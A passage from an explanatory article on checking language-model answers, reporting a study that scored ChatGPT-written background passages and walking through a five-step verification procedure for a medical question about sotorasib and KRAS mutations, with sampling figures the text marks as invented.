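Chen and colleagues selected background passages in a similar way. They had ChatGPT write five passages for each question and kept the one with the best combined score for factuality, relevance, coherence and informativeness. The factuality score again used retrieved evidence.

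This raised the average helpfulness of the passages from 0.146 to 0.209, a 43% increase. Helpfulness measures how much a passage improves the model's prediction of the correct answer, compared with random passages. But the share of valid answers rose only from 43.45% to 44.28%, or about four more in every 500. A more helpful passage can raise the probability of the correct answer and still leave another answer more likely.

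### A worked procedure for an expert question

Suppose a doctor asks whether sotorasib is likely to work against a tumour with the KRAS G12D mutation. The answer depends mainly on which mutation the drug targets. A program could combine the checks as follows, with invented sampling results:

1. **Ask for facts without a verdict.** The program asks the model what sotorasib targets and how it works. It leaves out the patient's mutation, because seeing "G12D" in the prompt could make the model more likely to name it as the target.
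2. **Resample in new requests.** The program asks ten times, without showing the model its earlier answers. Seven responses name G12C and three name G12D, which gives a semantic entropy of 0.88 bits. The model is unsure, but even ten matching answers wouldn't prove that it was right.
3. **Pick out the decisive facts.** The verdict depends on the drug's target. An error in its approval date wouldn't change the verdict, so the program can drop that claim instead of checking it.
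4. **Check the decisive facts outside the model.** The program looks for the target in the drug's official prescribing information, and records whether the source supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. Here, the source confirms G12C.
5. **Ask for the verdict in a new request.** The program supplies the question, the confirmed fact and its source, but not the earlier responses. The model should conclude that sotorasib is unlikely to work, because it targets a different mutation. The doctor can check both the source and the inference.

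Each step draws on evidence from separate experiments, but the full sequence is untested. A developer would need to try it on questions with known answers from the same field.

Results on those questions would also determine what the program should do if the search finds nothing. Suppose a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, so the program should answer only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. If answers given by seven of ten samples were right 60% of the time on earlier questions about drug targets, the program should abstain and tell the doctor which fact it couldn't confirm.
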